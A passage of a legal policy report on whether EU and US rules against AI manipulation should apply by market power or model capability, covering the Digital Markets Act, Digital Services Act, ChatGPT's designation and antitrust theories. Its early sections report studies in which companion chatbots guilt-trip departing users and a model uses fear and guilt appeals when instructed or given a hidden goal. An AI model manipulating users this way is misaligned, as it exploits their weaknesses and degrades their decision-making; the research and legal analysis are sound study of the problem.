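# Should AI manipulation rules depend on the deployer's market power or on the model's capability?

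## What is a regulatory trigger, and what would a good one track?

A regulatory trigger is the fact that brings a company, a model or a practice under a legal duty. Rules on manipulation by artificial intelligence (AI) restrict how chatbots and other AI systems may influence their users, and lawmakers who write them have to decide whom to bind. So far, lawmakers have used different triggers. The European Union's Digital Markets Act binds a few very large platform companies. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission proposed in November 2026, would cover unfair practices towards consumers by businesses of any size.

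The choice of trigger determines which companies a rule doesn't cover. A start-up whose companion chatbot runs on a modest model is neither a giant platform nor a developer of the most advanced AI, so a rule with either trigger would not apply to it, however it treats its users.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in AI research, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses instead of informing it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to shape someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade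 the person's decision-making. Rational persuasion also shapes beliefs and behaviour, but with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

A chatbot can argue for a political candidate without manipulating voters. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, cite experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

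Some companion apps manipulate users who say goodbye, trying to keep them talking without giving them a good reason to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user, chat briefly with six popular apps and then announce that it was leaving. Many of the replies tried to provoke guilt or curiosity. The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people, using their own companion chatbot. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral farewell, and 3.6 when the chatbot announced that it had one more thing to say. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. Anger helped to explain them for every type of manipulative reply tested, and curiosity also did, but only when the chatbot hinted that it had something more to say.

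Much influence falls between these two cases, such as El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and describes a minority view that no general definition is possible. A statute's coverage would depend on the definition it adopted. Guilt trips and nagging are hard to overlook, so a law that defined manipulation as hidden influence could miss a chatbot's plea not to be abandoned. Boine (2025), in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, similarly considers the AI Act's focus on subliminal techniques and purposeful manipulation too narrow.

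Fair persuasion can still lead to a bad result. In another example from El-Sayed and colleagues, sound arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child turns out to be allergic to it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that every manipulation attempt, even a failed one, does to a person's autonomy. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the person ends up worse off.

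### Developers, deployers and duties

A developer trains a model, and a deployer makes it available to users and decides what the product is optimised for. One company may do both, but often these are separate companies. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, were deployers when they built their experimental companion. OpenAI had trained the underlying model, GPT-4, and the researchers chose the farewell lines.

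The AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from everyday speech. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It defines a deployer as whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds a companion app on another firm's model and sells it under its own brand is a deployer in the everyday sense, but will often be a provider under the Act.

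A trigger determines who a rule covers, and is separate from the duties the rule then imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, show that lawmakers can choose the two separately. A statute could apply to any company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and then regulate the company's governance and its defences against insider sabotage, neither of which is a property of the model. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), crossing it brings duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report incidents. If those duties are too weak, changing the trigger would not strengthen them.

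### The families of trigger

Many triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, defines a threshold as a decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and places whoever exceeds it under closer scrutiny. Other triggers depend on a classification or a legal finding instead. Six families of triggers matter for manipulation.

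| Trigger | Fact that brings the duty | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The firm has substantial market power: it can worsen price or quality without losing enough customers to make this unprofitable | EU antitrust law on abuse of a dominant position |
| Reach | Many people use the service | The EU Digital Services Act's extra scrutiny of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
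| Captivity | Leaving the service is costly for its users, whatever its market share | A companion app whose users would lose years of shared history |
| Capability or compute | The model is able enough, or took enough computation to train | The AI Act's line at 10^25 FLOP |
| Risk tier | The use belongs to a class that the law lists | AI that screens job applicants, under the AI Act |
| Conduct | The company engages in the practice | Dark patterns, under the proposed Digital Fairness Act |

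Dark patterns are interface or conversational designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) examines the proposed Digital Fairness Act, and a ban on dark patterns is one of the Act's central parts. The proposal is not law, and the European Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions on it the day after it was published (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

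Real statutes combine different types of triggers. The Digital Markets Act, for instance, covers companies based on both their size and their position between businesses and their customers.

### Missing the harmful, burdening the harmless

Most triggers are proxies for harm. Lawmakers cannot see harm in advance, so they pick something visible that they expect to accompany it. A trigger is under-inclusive when it misses harmful cases and over-inclusive when it burdens harmless ones.

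The California working group found that triggers based on general company characteristics, such as headcount, can miss a small developer with an influential model (its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek) and also cover large firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the same two problems with training compute. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading models at coding. As computation grew cheaper, the threshold would also have covered more and more models that were no longer near the frontier. A later amendment added a cost test of $100 million to slow that expansion.

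A lower threshold misses fewer harmful cases but catches more harmless ones. Reducing both errors requires a quantity that tracks the harm more closely, but such a quantity may be hard to use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers when a quantity can be measured, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but nobody can count a product's users until it launches. Outside checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may decide that it does not. The report cites an earlier New York law on AI that had this problem.

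### An accounting of harm

To compare triggers it helps to break the harm into parts. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The formula below divides the probability more finely and adds scale. It comes from no statute or study and is only a device for comparing triggers:

expected harm = people reached × chance that the system attempts manipulation × effect per attempt × severity × how long users stay exposed

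The units are consistent if the chance of an attempt is measured per person per month, the effect is the probability that an attempt changes what the person does, the severity is the loss when an attempt succeeds, and the exposure is a number of months.

Dominance bears on both reach and exposure, since a dominant firm tends to have many users with few alternatives. A user count measures only reach, while exposure depends partly on how hard it is for users to leave. Capability bears on the effect of each attempt, and training compute is a proxy for capability. Risk tiers mostly reflect severity, because lawmakers list the uses in which a bad decision can deprive a person of a job or a loan. A conduct rule targets the attempt itself, but it can be applied only after someone detects an attempt that has already happened.

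The remaining factor is the chance that a model attempts manipulation, which none of these triggers measures directly in advance. That chance varies a great deal, depending on the deployer's incentives and how the developer trained the model. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies. In the conversations about public policy, they counted manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. When they instructed the model to use such cues, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8% did. The model was the same in both cases, so its capability cannot explain the difference.

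The companion apps differed even more. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies to 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 31% on Replika, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. They attribute the contrast to design intent. That is plausible, but a single wellness app is weak evidence, and the apps also differed in their models and characters.

More manipulation attempts do not necessarily cause proportionately more harm. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a model instructed to manipulate often changed no more minds than one given only a goal, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. The model influenced people most on finance and least on health. The effect per attempt therefore depends on the tactic and the subject as well as the model. The measured effects also included any honest persuasion the model used.

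An example shows how the factors trade off. All the figures in it are invented.

| Factor (invented figures) | Large assistant | Small companion app |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 50,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance of an attempt, per person per month | 0.2% | 50% |
| Chance that an attempt works | 10% | 5% |
| Loss per successful attempt | €20 | €20 |
| Months of exposure | 6 | 12 |
| Expected harm | €1.2 million | €1.2 million |

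Each service makes 100,000 attempts a month. The assistant's attempts work twice as often, but the app's users stay twice as long, so their expected harm is the same. A reach trigger at 45 million users would cover the assistant but not the app, as would a capability trigger set between the two models. A captivity trigger set at nine months would cover only the app. If the assistant's deployer starts rewarding the model for long conversations and the chance of an attempt rises from 0.2% to 2%, the assistant's expected harm rises tenfold to €12 million, while every other row stays the same. If the companion app stops manipulating users, its expected harm falls to zero, but the captivity trigger would still apply to it.

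The formula adds up losses without regard to who bears them, even though €1.2 million comes to about two cents per user of the assistant and €6 per user of the app. It also multiplies averages, which understates the harm if a system targets the people most likely to give way. Finally, it counts only outcome harm. A lawmaker who objects to the attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds, would drop effect and severity from the formula, which would remove the factor that capability affects most directly.

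The deployer's market power and the model's capability might each predict the chance of a manipulation attempt, though neither measures it directly. Market power could predict it if firms manipulate more when their users cannot easily leave. But firms facing more competition might instead manipulate the most, because they fear losing users. Capability could predict it if stronger models attempt manipulation more readily. Even if they don't, capability could matter if stronger models succeed so much more often that the other factors hardly count.

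## How do EU platform laws tie duties to a company's size?

The European Union has two laws that place extra duties on very large online services. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) aims to keep digital markets open to competitors and fair to the businesses and people who depend on them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and wider risks to society. Both use a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. But each law applies the threshold only to certain types of service, which lawmakers defined before chatbots were widely used.

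### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) binds only companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. It lists ten types of "core platform service": online intermediation services (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. A company that offers none of these cannot be a gatekeeper, however large it is.

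A company that does offer one must also meet three requirements. Article 3 of the Act states each in general terms, then gives figures at which the Commission presumes the company meets it.

| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states |
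| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position | Both user figures met in each of the last three financial years |

The Commission counts money and users, and treats three years of high counts as a sign that rivals cannot easily displace the company. None of these figures measures market power directly. The Commission doesn't have to define a market or show that the company dominates it, as it would under Article 102 of the EU treaty, the antitrust rule on abuse of dominance.

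A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate the company. The company must comply with the Act's duties within six months of the decision that lists its service.

The company can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, it does not meet the general requirements. On 27 November 2025, for example, Apple told the European Commission that Apple Ads and Apple Maps had reached the thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway for businesses. The Commission designated neither. It had earlier accepted similar arguments from Alphabet and Microsoft about Gmail and Outlook.com, partly because email runs on open standards.

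The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the figures, after a market investigation that it tries to finish within 12 months. It may consider factors such as the company's size, network effects, data and user lock-in, "including switching costs and behavioural bias" that make it harder for users to leave. In April 2024, the Commission designated Apple for iPadOS, its tablet operating system, although the number of end users was just below the threshold. It cited their lock-in as one reason.

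Having captive users can therefore count towards a company's designation as a gatekeeper, but the company must still meet the other requirements. If no businesses reach customers through a companion app, for example, the app is not a gateway, and the Commission cannot designate its owner however painful users would find it to leave.

According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers by April 2026: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The designations covered 23 services, none of them a virtual assistant or a standalone chatbot.

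### What Article 13 forbids

The DMA's nearest equivalent to a ban on manipulation is Article 13(6), part of the article headed "Anti-circumvention". It prohibits a gatekeeper from making it unduly difficult for people to exercise their rights under the Act, including by "subverting end users' or business users' autonomy, decision-making, or free choice" through the design of an interface.

The quoted phrase comes from a paragraph that prohibits gatekeepers from giving a worse service to users who exercise the rights and choices in Articles 5, 6 and 7, and from making those rights and choices unduly difficult to exercise. Subverting autonomy is an example of how a gatekeeper might do the second, so the phrase is not a general ban on dark patterns. The neighbouring paragraphs support this reading. Article 13(4) forbids any behaviour that undermines compliance with the same three articles,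 including "behavioural techniques or interface design", and Article 13(7) allows the Commission to open proceedings when a gatekeeper uses such methods to circumvent them. Manipulation therefore breaches Article 13 only if it defeats one of the Act's other duties.

Whether a manipulative reply is illegal then depends on what the user was trying to do. Suppose a gatekeeper builds a chatbot into a designated service, and a user refuses to let the company combine their personal data across its products. If the chatbot replies, "I thought we trusted each other," it is pressuring the user over a choice that Article 5(2) protects, and the company is probably in breach. After a refusal, Article 5(2) also bars the gatekeeper from asking again for the same purpose more than once within a year.

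A chatbot's plea to a user who is closing an account might also be illegal, because Article 6(13) requires that people can end the service without undue difficulty. But if the user only says good night and the chatbot tries to make them feel guilty for leaving, it doesn't interfere with any right in Articles 5 to 7. The farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied would therefore be lawful under the DMA even if a gatekeeper sent them. The DMA also wouldn't prohibit a gatekeeper's chatbot from trying to frighten a user into changing their vote.

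It is less clear whether a chatbot's words count as part of an "interface". This may not matter much here, since Article 13(4) covers behaviour of any nature that undermines the Act's duties. It would matter more if lawmakers copied the wording of Article 13(6) into a general ban.

### The Meta consent decision

On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for denying users the choice that Article 5(2) protects. From November 2023, Facebook and Instagram users in the EU could either pay a monthly subscription for a version without advertisements, or use the service free of charge and consent to Meta combining their personal data for personalised advertising. The Commission found that Meta should also have offered an equivalent service that used less of their data, and that without this option their consent was not freely given. The fine covered the period from March 2024, when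 Meta's duties began, to November 2024, when it introduced a version with less personalised advertising. Meta disputed the finding.

The case shows that a size-based law can cover pressure on users' decisions. The Commission had to show only that users lacked the choice the Act requires, not that Meta had deceived anyone or exploited a bias. A lack of choice is much easier to prove than manipulation. But the duty protects only one specific decision. If Meta had put equal pressure on people to spend another hour on Instagram, Article 5(2) would not have applied.

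In its 2026 review, the European Commission reported that a "significant share" of users now refuse to let gatekeepers combine their data. It gave no percentage, and it was assessing a law it enforces. If many people do refuse, the rule may limit manipulation indirectly, because a company with less data about a person has less to personalise its messages with. The Commission has also raised the rule with gatekeepers over the data they use to train AI models and inform the models' answers.

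### Why chatbots fit the list poorly

A firm that offers only a chatbot could pass the DMA's financial test. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, several times the €75 billion threshold. It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as a core platform service, which the DMA also requires.

One candidate is virtual assistants, which the Act defines as software that handles requests or questions and, on that basis, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". A chatbot that books hotels or operates the lights at home seems to fit this definition, and it also gains business users as developers connect their own services to it. A companion app that only talks does not provide access to other services or control devices, so the definition covers assistants with many practical uses better than it covers the products that depend most on an emotional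 bond. The European Commission said in the staff paper published with its review that no company had notified it of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds.

The other candidate category is search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), both lawyers, write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that designation of ChatGPT under the DMA "no longer looks far-fetched" if OpenAI meets the thresholds. The Commission has already accepted that some chatbots can be search engines for DMA purposes. Search Engine Journal reports that under a July 2026 decision, chatbots with search functions can obtain search data from Google if they meet the Act's definition of a search engine. That decision benefits chatbots as competitors, whereas designating one as a gatekeeper would use the same definition to impose duties on it.

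A chatbot inside a designated service is easier to classify. The European Commission says in its question-and-answer page, *DMA Review*, that the DMA already covers AI technology that is an integral part of a designated service. So the same model can fall under the DMA when a gatekeeper builds it into a search engine, but outside it when a start-up offers it as a separate app.

During the review, many respondents asked the Commission to extend the law. Some wanted a new category of core platform service for generative AI, covering both models and chatbots. Others wanted the definition of search engines to mention AI services explicitly. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and organisations affiliated with them, urged caution. They argued that AI companies compete strongly, that the services are still new and that the sector lacks the structural problems of older digital markets. The International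 Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank that is often sceptical of competition regulation, has also argued that AI markets are still too fluid to justify such intervention.

The objection has some force against applying the DMA to chatbots, because the DMA exists to deal with entrenched market positions. If users can easily switch chatbots and often do, it makes little sense to call any of them a gatekeeper. But such a market can still contain manipulative products, so the objection leaves open whether some other law should restrict what chatbots do to users.

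The Commission accepted neither position in full. In April 2026 it concluded that the DMA was fit for purpose and needed no amendment, and said it would keep the designation criteria unchanged. It also said that parts of the AI industry share features with other digital markets, such as economies of scale and network effects. It promised to consider whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, and whether to open a market investigation into adding AI services to the DMA's list.

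Designating a virtual assistant would be much faster than adding a category, because the Commission can do it under the existing law. To add a category, the Commission would first have up to 18 months to investigate and report, and would then propose an amendment for the European Parliament and the Council to adopt.

The Digital Markets Act is slow to take effect when the Commission relies on the size thresholds alone. If ChatGPT's search function first met both user thresholds in 2025, it would complete the required three financial years of meeting them at the end of 2027. The first duties would then begin in about November 2028, after notification, the Commission's 45 working days to decide and six months for compliance. The Commission can act sooner if it foresees that a company will become entrenched, but it can then impose only some of the Act's duties. These include data portability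 and easy termination, but not the consent rule that it enforced against Meta.

### The 45 million line in the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) reaches large services faster than the *Digital Markets Act* does, because it has no three-year condition and no test of turnover or business users. Article 33 covers online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designates them as "very large", and their additional duties begin four months after it notifies them.

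The main duty, in Article 34, is to assess at least once a year the systemic risks, meaning broad risks to society, that arise from the design, functioning or use of the service. They include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must then take reasonable measures to reduce these risks and pay for an independent audit.

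This list includes several possible effects of manipulation, though manipulation is not a separate item. A chatbot that used fear to change votes would pose a risk to elections, and one that made lonely users feel guilty for leaving would pose a risk to mental well-being. The Act's preamble also mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. But Article 34 does not prohibit any particular message. A company could comply while still running a chatbot that sometimes manipulates people, provided it identified the risk and adopted measures that the auditors and the Commission considered adequate.

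Vermeulen and Lemoine note that designation also lets researchers vetted by the authorities request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its countermeasures work. With good access to data, these researchers could also estimate how often ChatGPT attempts manipulation, which a user count does not measure.

### ChatGPT's designation

ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to enter the DSA's strictest tier. OpenAI reported about 41.3 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 31 March 2025, just below the threshold. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT faces EU's toughest platform rules after 120 million users* reported an average of 120.4 million for the six months to 30 September 2025, a figure that became public on 22 October 2025. The same day, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that an assessment had begun and that such services needed case-by-case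 analysis, according to Euronews (2025).

The analysis took longer than the Commission had planned. Agence Europe reported in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, wrote in February 2026 that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of the year. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. By then OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million users for the six months to 31 March 2026.

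The new duties begin four months after notification, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the official notice, the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Press accounts disagree about the date. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December, and Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) gives the end of November. The November date is too early, since four months from 31 August is the end of December.

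The first additional duties will therefore apply more than 14 months after the publication of a figure far above the threshold. The decision to designate took ten of those months. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe, which may give the company a new reason to influence what users buy. Once the duties apply, OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a repository of the advertisements.

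### Whether the designation reaches ordinary chat

The figure of 159.1 million users covers only ChatGPT's search function. In many conversations, a user asks for advice or company and the model answers from what it learned in training, without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to queries, including by searching the web.

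*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) illustrates the uncertainty with an example from local politics. The DSA's duties should now apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in an election, but they may not apply when the person discusses with it whom to vote for, which offers far more opportunity for manipulation.

An earlier designation supports the narrow reading. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (January 2026) also described WhatsApp as a hybrid service. The Commission based the designation on Channels, a feature for broadcasting updates to a wide audience, which it distinguished from private messaging.

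Vermeulen and Lemoine argue for a broader reading. The decision on ChatGPT does not appear to separate its functions, and Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which they argue could include the chat function. The Commission uses similar language in its notice, claiming the power to examine the functionalities behind the designated services and, "where applicable, any related system".

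The broader reading seems more practical for ChatGPT than for WhatsApp. On WhatsApp, broadcasts and private messages are separate features with different authors. A single ChatGPT conversation can mix answers that draw on the web with answers that do not, and the user may hardly notice the difference. A risk assessment limited to the answers that used search would be difficult to carry out. Still, no court has ruled on the question, and the Commission has yet to show how it will supervise the service.

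A chatbot that has no search function and doesn't publish users' content is neither a search engine nor an online platform, so the 45-million-user threshold doesn't apply to it, however many users it has. A companion app that lets users publish characters for others to talk to might count as a platform because of the publishing, regardless of how its characters treat people.

### Who the dark-pattern ban binds

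Article 25 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, directly bans manipulation. It forbids providers of online platforms to design or operate their interfaces "in a way that deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike Article 13 of the DMA, it does not depend on another duty. It applies both above and below the 45 million user threshold, except to micro and small enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

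However, the wording of Article 25 does not cover search engines. It applies to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store content for their users and spread it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. Search engines have a separate definition, and the additional duties for very large ones are in a different section of the Act. In its notice on the August designations, the Commission also distinguishes the two. It says Reddit and Roblox were already subject to the general rules for platforms, and ChatGPT to those for search engines. Designation therefore obliges OpenAI to assess whether ChatGPT harms elections or mental health, but it does not bring ChatGPT under Article 25's ban on manipulative design.

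If the Commission had classified ChatGPT as a platform, Article 25 would have applied. But Stan argues that the label would have wrongly implied that a model's output is someone else's material, because platform laws generally protect companies from liability for content their users upload. The label would also have fit the Act's definition poorly, since the model writes the replies itself and most conversations are private.

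Even for platforms, Article 25 does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (the EU's main law on misleading and aggressive selling) or the General Data Protection Regulation already covers. Those laws cover much of the manipulation aimed at consumers, including many tricks for getting consent to data use. The exception avoids duplicate rules, but it leaves little for Article 25 to regulate. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would strengthen consumer law instead.

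### The DETOUR bill

In 2019, US Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, which combined a direct ban on dark patterns with a high size threshold. Sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but Congress has not passed it.

The 2019 bill applied to a "large online operator", meaning an online service with more than 100 million authenticated users in any 30-day period. It barred these operators from designing interfaces with the purpose or substantial effect of impairing users' autonomy, decision-making or choice in order to obtain their consent or data. It also restricted designs that encouraged compulsive use among children under 13, and psychological experiments on users without their informed consent.

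DETOUR had no list of service types like those in the EU laws, so a chatbot with enough registered users would have qualified whether or not it searched the web or connected businesses with customers. Digital Watch put ChatGPT at around 700 million weekly users worldwide in late 2025, so ChatGPT would probably have been covered, but a companion app with a few million users would not have been.

The ban had a narrow purpose, dealing mainly with how companies obtain permission and data, as the DMA's consent rule does. Its drafters were thinking of consent screens and privacy settings. A lawyer might argue that it also covers a chatbot that guilts an adult into staying, because each further message gives the company more data, but a court might well reject that argument.

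The size threshold is also harder to justify for a ban than for the DSA's duties. Audits and yearly risk assessments are expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong, which is a good reason to spare small firms. A ban on dark patterns costs an honest small firm much less, and users of small firms benefit from it as much as users of large ones. The best argument for exempting small firms is that phrases such as "substantial effect" are vague, so a company with no legal department might abandon harmless designs because it could not tell whether they were legal.

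## Can antitrust law treat manipulation as an abuse of dominance?

The EU's main antitrust rule on powerful companies is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It has no user threshold and no list of services, so it can apply to a chatbot that falls outside both the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. But an authority must prove that the company is dominant and that it abused its position. No EU court has ruled that manipulating customers is an abuse in itself. Legal scholars have proposed two arguments that it can be, one based on harm to rivals and the other on harm to customers.

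### The steps of a case

An Article 102 case normally starts with a market, meaning a group of products that customers treat as substitutes. The authority must show that the company dominates this market and has abused its position in a way that may affect trade between member states. The company can avoid liability by giving an objective justification for its conduct, such as a technical need.

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, went through these steps provisionally when it opened a case about Meta AI, the chatbot that Meta began adding to WhatsApp in Italy in March 2025 (AGCM, 2025). A standard way to define a market is to ask whether customers would switch if the price rose by 5 to 10%. WhatsApp is free for ordinary users, so AGCM looked instead at what the product does, what people use it for and what stops them from switching. It identified two markets, one for consumer messaging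 apps and one for chatbots that answer general questions.

The EU Court of Justice defines dominance as economic strength that lets a company act largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. It normally presumes dominance when a company has at least half the market. AGCM, Italy's competition authority, reported that about 90% of Italians used WhatsApp every month, compared with 47.7% for Messenger, which Meta also owns, and 47.2% for Telegram. Many people use several apps, so these figures are not market shares, but AGCM concluded that Meta had well over half of the messaging market.

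AGCM suspected Meta of tying Meta AI to WhatsApp, which means making people who want one product take the other with it. WhatsApp users had not asked for Meta AI and could not remove its icon. AGCM did not claim that Meta dominated the chatbot market, but a company can break Article 102 by using its power in one market to distort competition in another.

Dominance is legal, but the Court of Justice said in its 1983 Michelin judgment that a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. Some practices that are lawful for smaller rivals, such as rewarding customers for buying only from one supplier, can therefore be illegal for a dominant company. The Court framed this responsibility as a duty towards competition rather than a duty to look after customers.

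### Excluding rivals and exploiting customers

Akman (2024), in *A Critical Inquiry Into ‘Abuse’ In EU Competition Law*, explains that lawyers distinguish exclusionary from exploitative abuse, although the text of Article 102 does not. A dominant company commits an exclusionary abuse when it shuts out competitors by unfair means, which harms consumers indirectly. It commits an exploitative abuse when it harms its customers directly, for example through higher prices or lower quality. The European Commission has mostly pursued exclusionary abuses. Akman adds that neither scholars nor courts have agreed on what exactly makes conduct abusive.

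If a dominant company's chatbot made users feel guilty for saying goodbye, as some of the companion apps in De Freitas and colleagues' study did, the obvious charge would be exploitation, because the company would have made its product worse for its users. An authority could allege exclusion only if prolonging conversations also weakened competitors, perhaps by keeping users from trying other chatbots.

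Misleading customers has counted as an exclusionary abuse before. In 2024 the Commission fined the drug maker Teva €462.6 million, partly for hindering a competing multiple sclerosis medicine by spreading misleading information about it among doctors and other decision-makers.

### Hypernudging as self-preferencing

A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as a new default setting, that makes people more likely to choose one option. The legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" in 2017 for nudges that a computer system personalises and keeps adjusting as it learns how the person responds. In *The future of anticompetitive self-preferencing* (2023), Morozovaite argues that voice assistants are especially well placed to hypernudge people, and that a dominant company could use this to favour its own products.

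Suppose someone asks a voice assistant for running shoes. A website could show dozens of pairs, but the assistant reads out one or two. Over several months, it learns that this person accepts most suggestions late in the evening, and more when it mentions low stock. If the company that owns the assistant also sells shoes, the company can use this to win sales that other sellers would have won on price or quality.

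Self-preferencing is when a company uses a service it controls to favour its own products over rivals'. In 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own shopping service a prominent place in search results and demoting competing services. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Morozovaite's argument would extend the same reasoning from search results that everyone can see to personal suggestions that only one user hears.

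The precedent makes this the easier of the two arguments to bring under existing law, but the argument covers only part of the problem. It would not apply if the assistant used the same tricks to sell whichever brand paid the highest commission, because its owner would not be favouring its own products. An assistant that always named its owner's shoes might still break the law, even if it used no personal data or psychological pressure. Under this theory, the authority has to prove that the company harmed competition, and manipulation matters only as the way the company did so.

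Morozovaite's doctoral thesis, *Taming Digital Influence* (2024), also considers political microtargeting, where the harm is to democracy and rival sellers may lose nothing. It treats this case as a question about where competition law's boundaries should lie. The thesis concludes that existing theories can be applied to hypernudging, and argues that competition law should do more to shape digital markets in line with EU values.

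### Manipulation as exploitation

In *Manipulation into Unsustainable Consumer Choices as Exploitative Abuse of Dominance*, Mäihäniemi (2024) argues that a dominant platform reduces consumer welfare, understood as people's well-being, when it manipulates people into overspending or buying unsustainable products, and that authorities could treat this harm to customers as an exploitative abuse. They would not need to find a rival that lost business. The argument could therefore cover a dominant company's chatbot that pressured users into buying a more expensive subscription.

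The text of Article 102 gives some support for treating manipulation as an abuse, since its examples of abuse include imposing "unfair trading conditions". The nearest precedent is the Commission's 2024 decision to fine Apple €1.84 billion (Setari and Siragusa) for barring music streaming services from telling iPhone users inside their apps about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. The Commission found Apple's terms unfair partly because they kept users from making informed choices. However, Apple imposed those terms on app developers in a written contract, which is much easier to prove than pressure that varies between conversations.

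Mäihäniemi's approach must also distinguish manipulation from choices that merely turn out badly. Someone who buys the cheaper, less sustainable product out of habit may not have been influenced by anyone. In excessive-pricing cases, an authority can compare the price with the seller's costs or with prices elsewhere. For a chatbot, the comparison might be with a neutral version of the same product, like the one that gave a plain farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

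If small companies use the same tricks just as successfully, a dominant company can argue that its conduct has nothing to do with its market power. German courts disagreed over a similar point in a case against Facebook, which led to the most important EU judgment on market power and free choice.

### Meta v Bundeskartellamt

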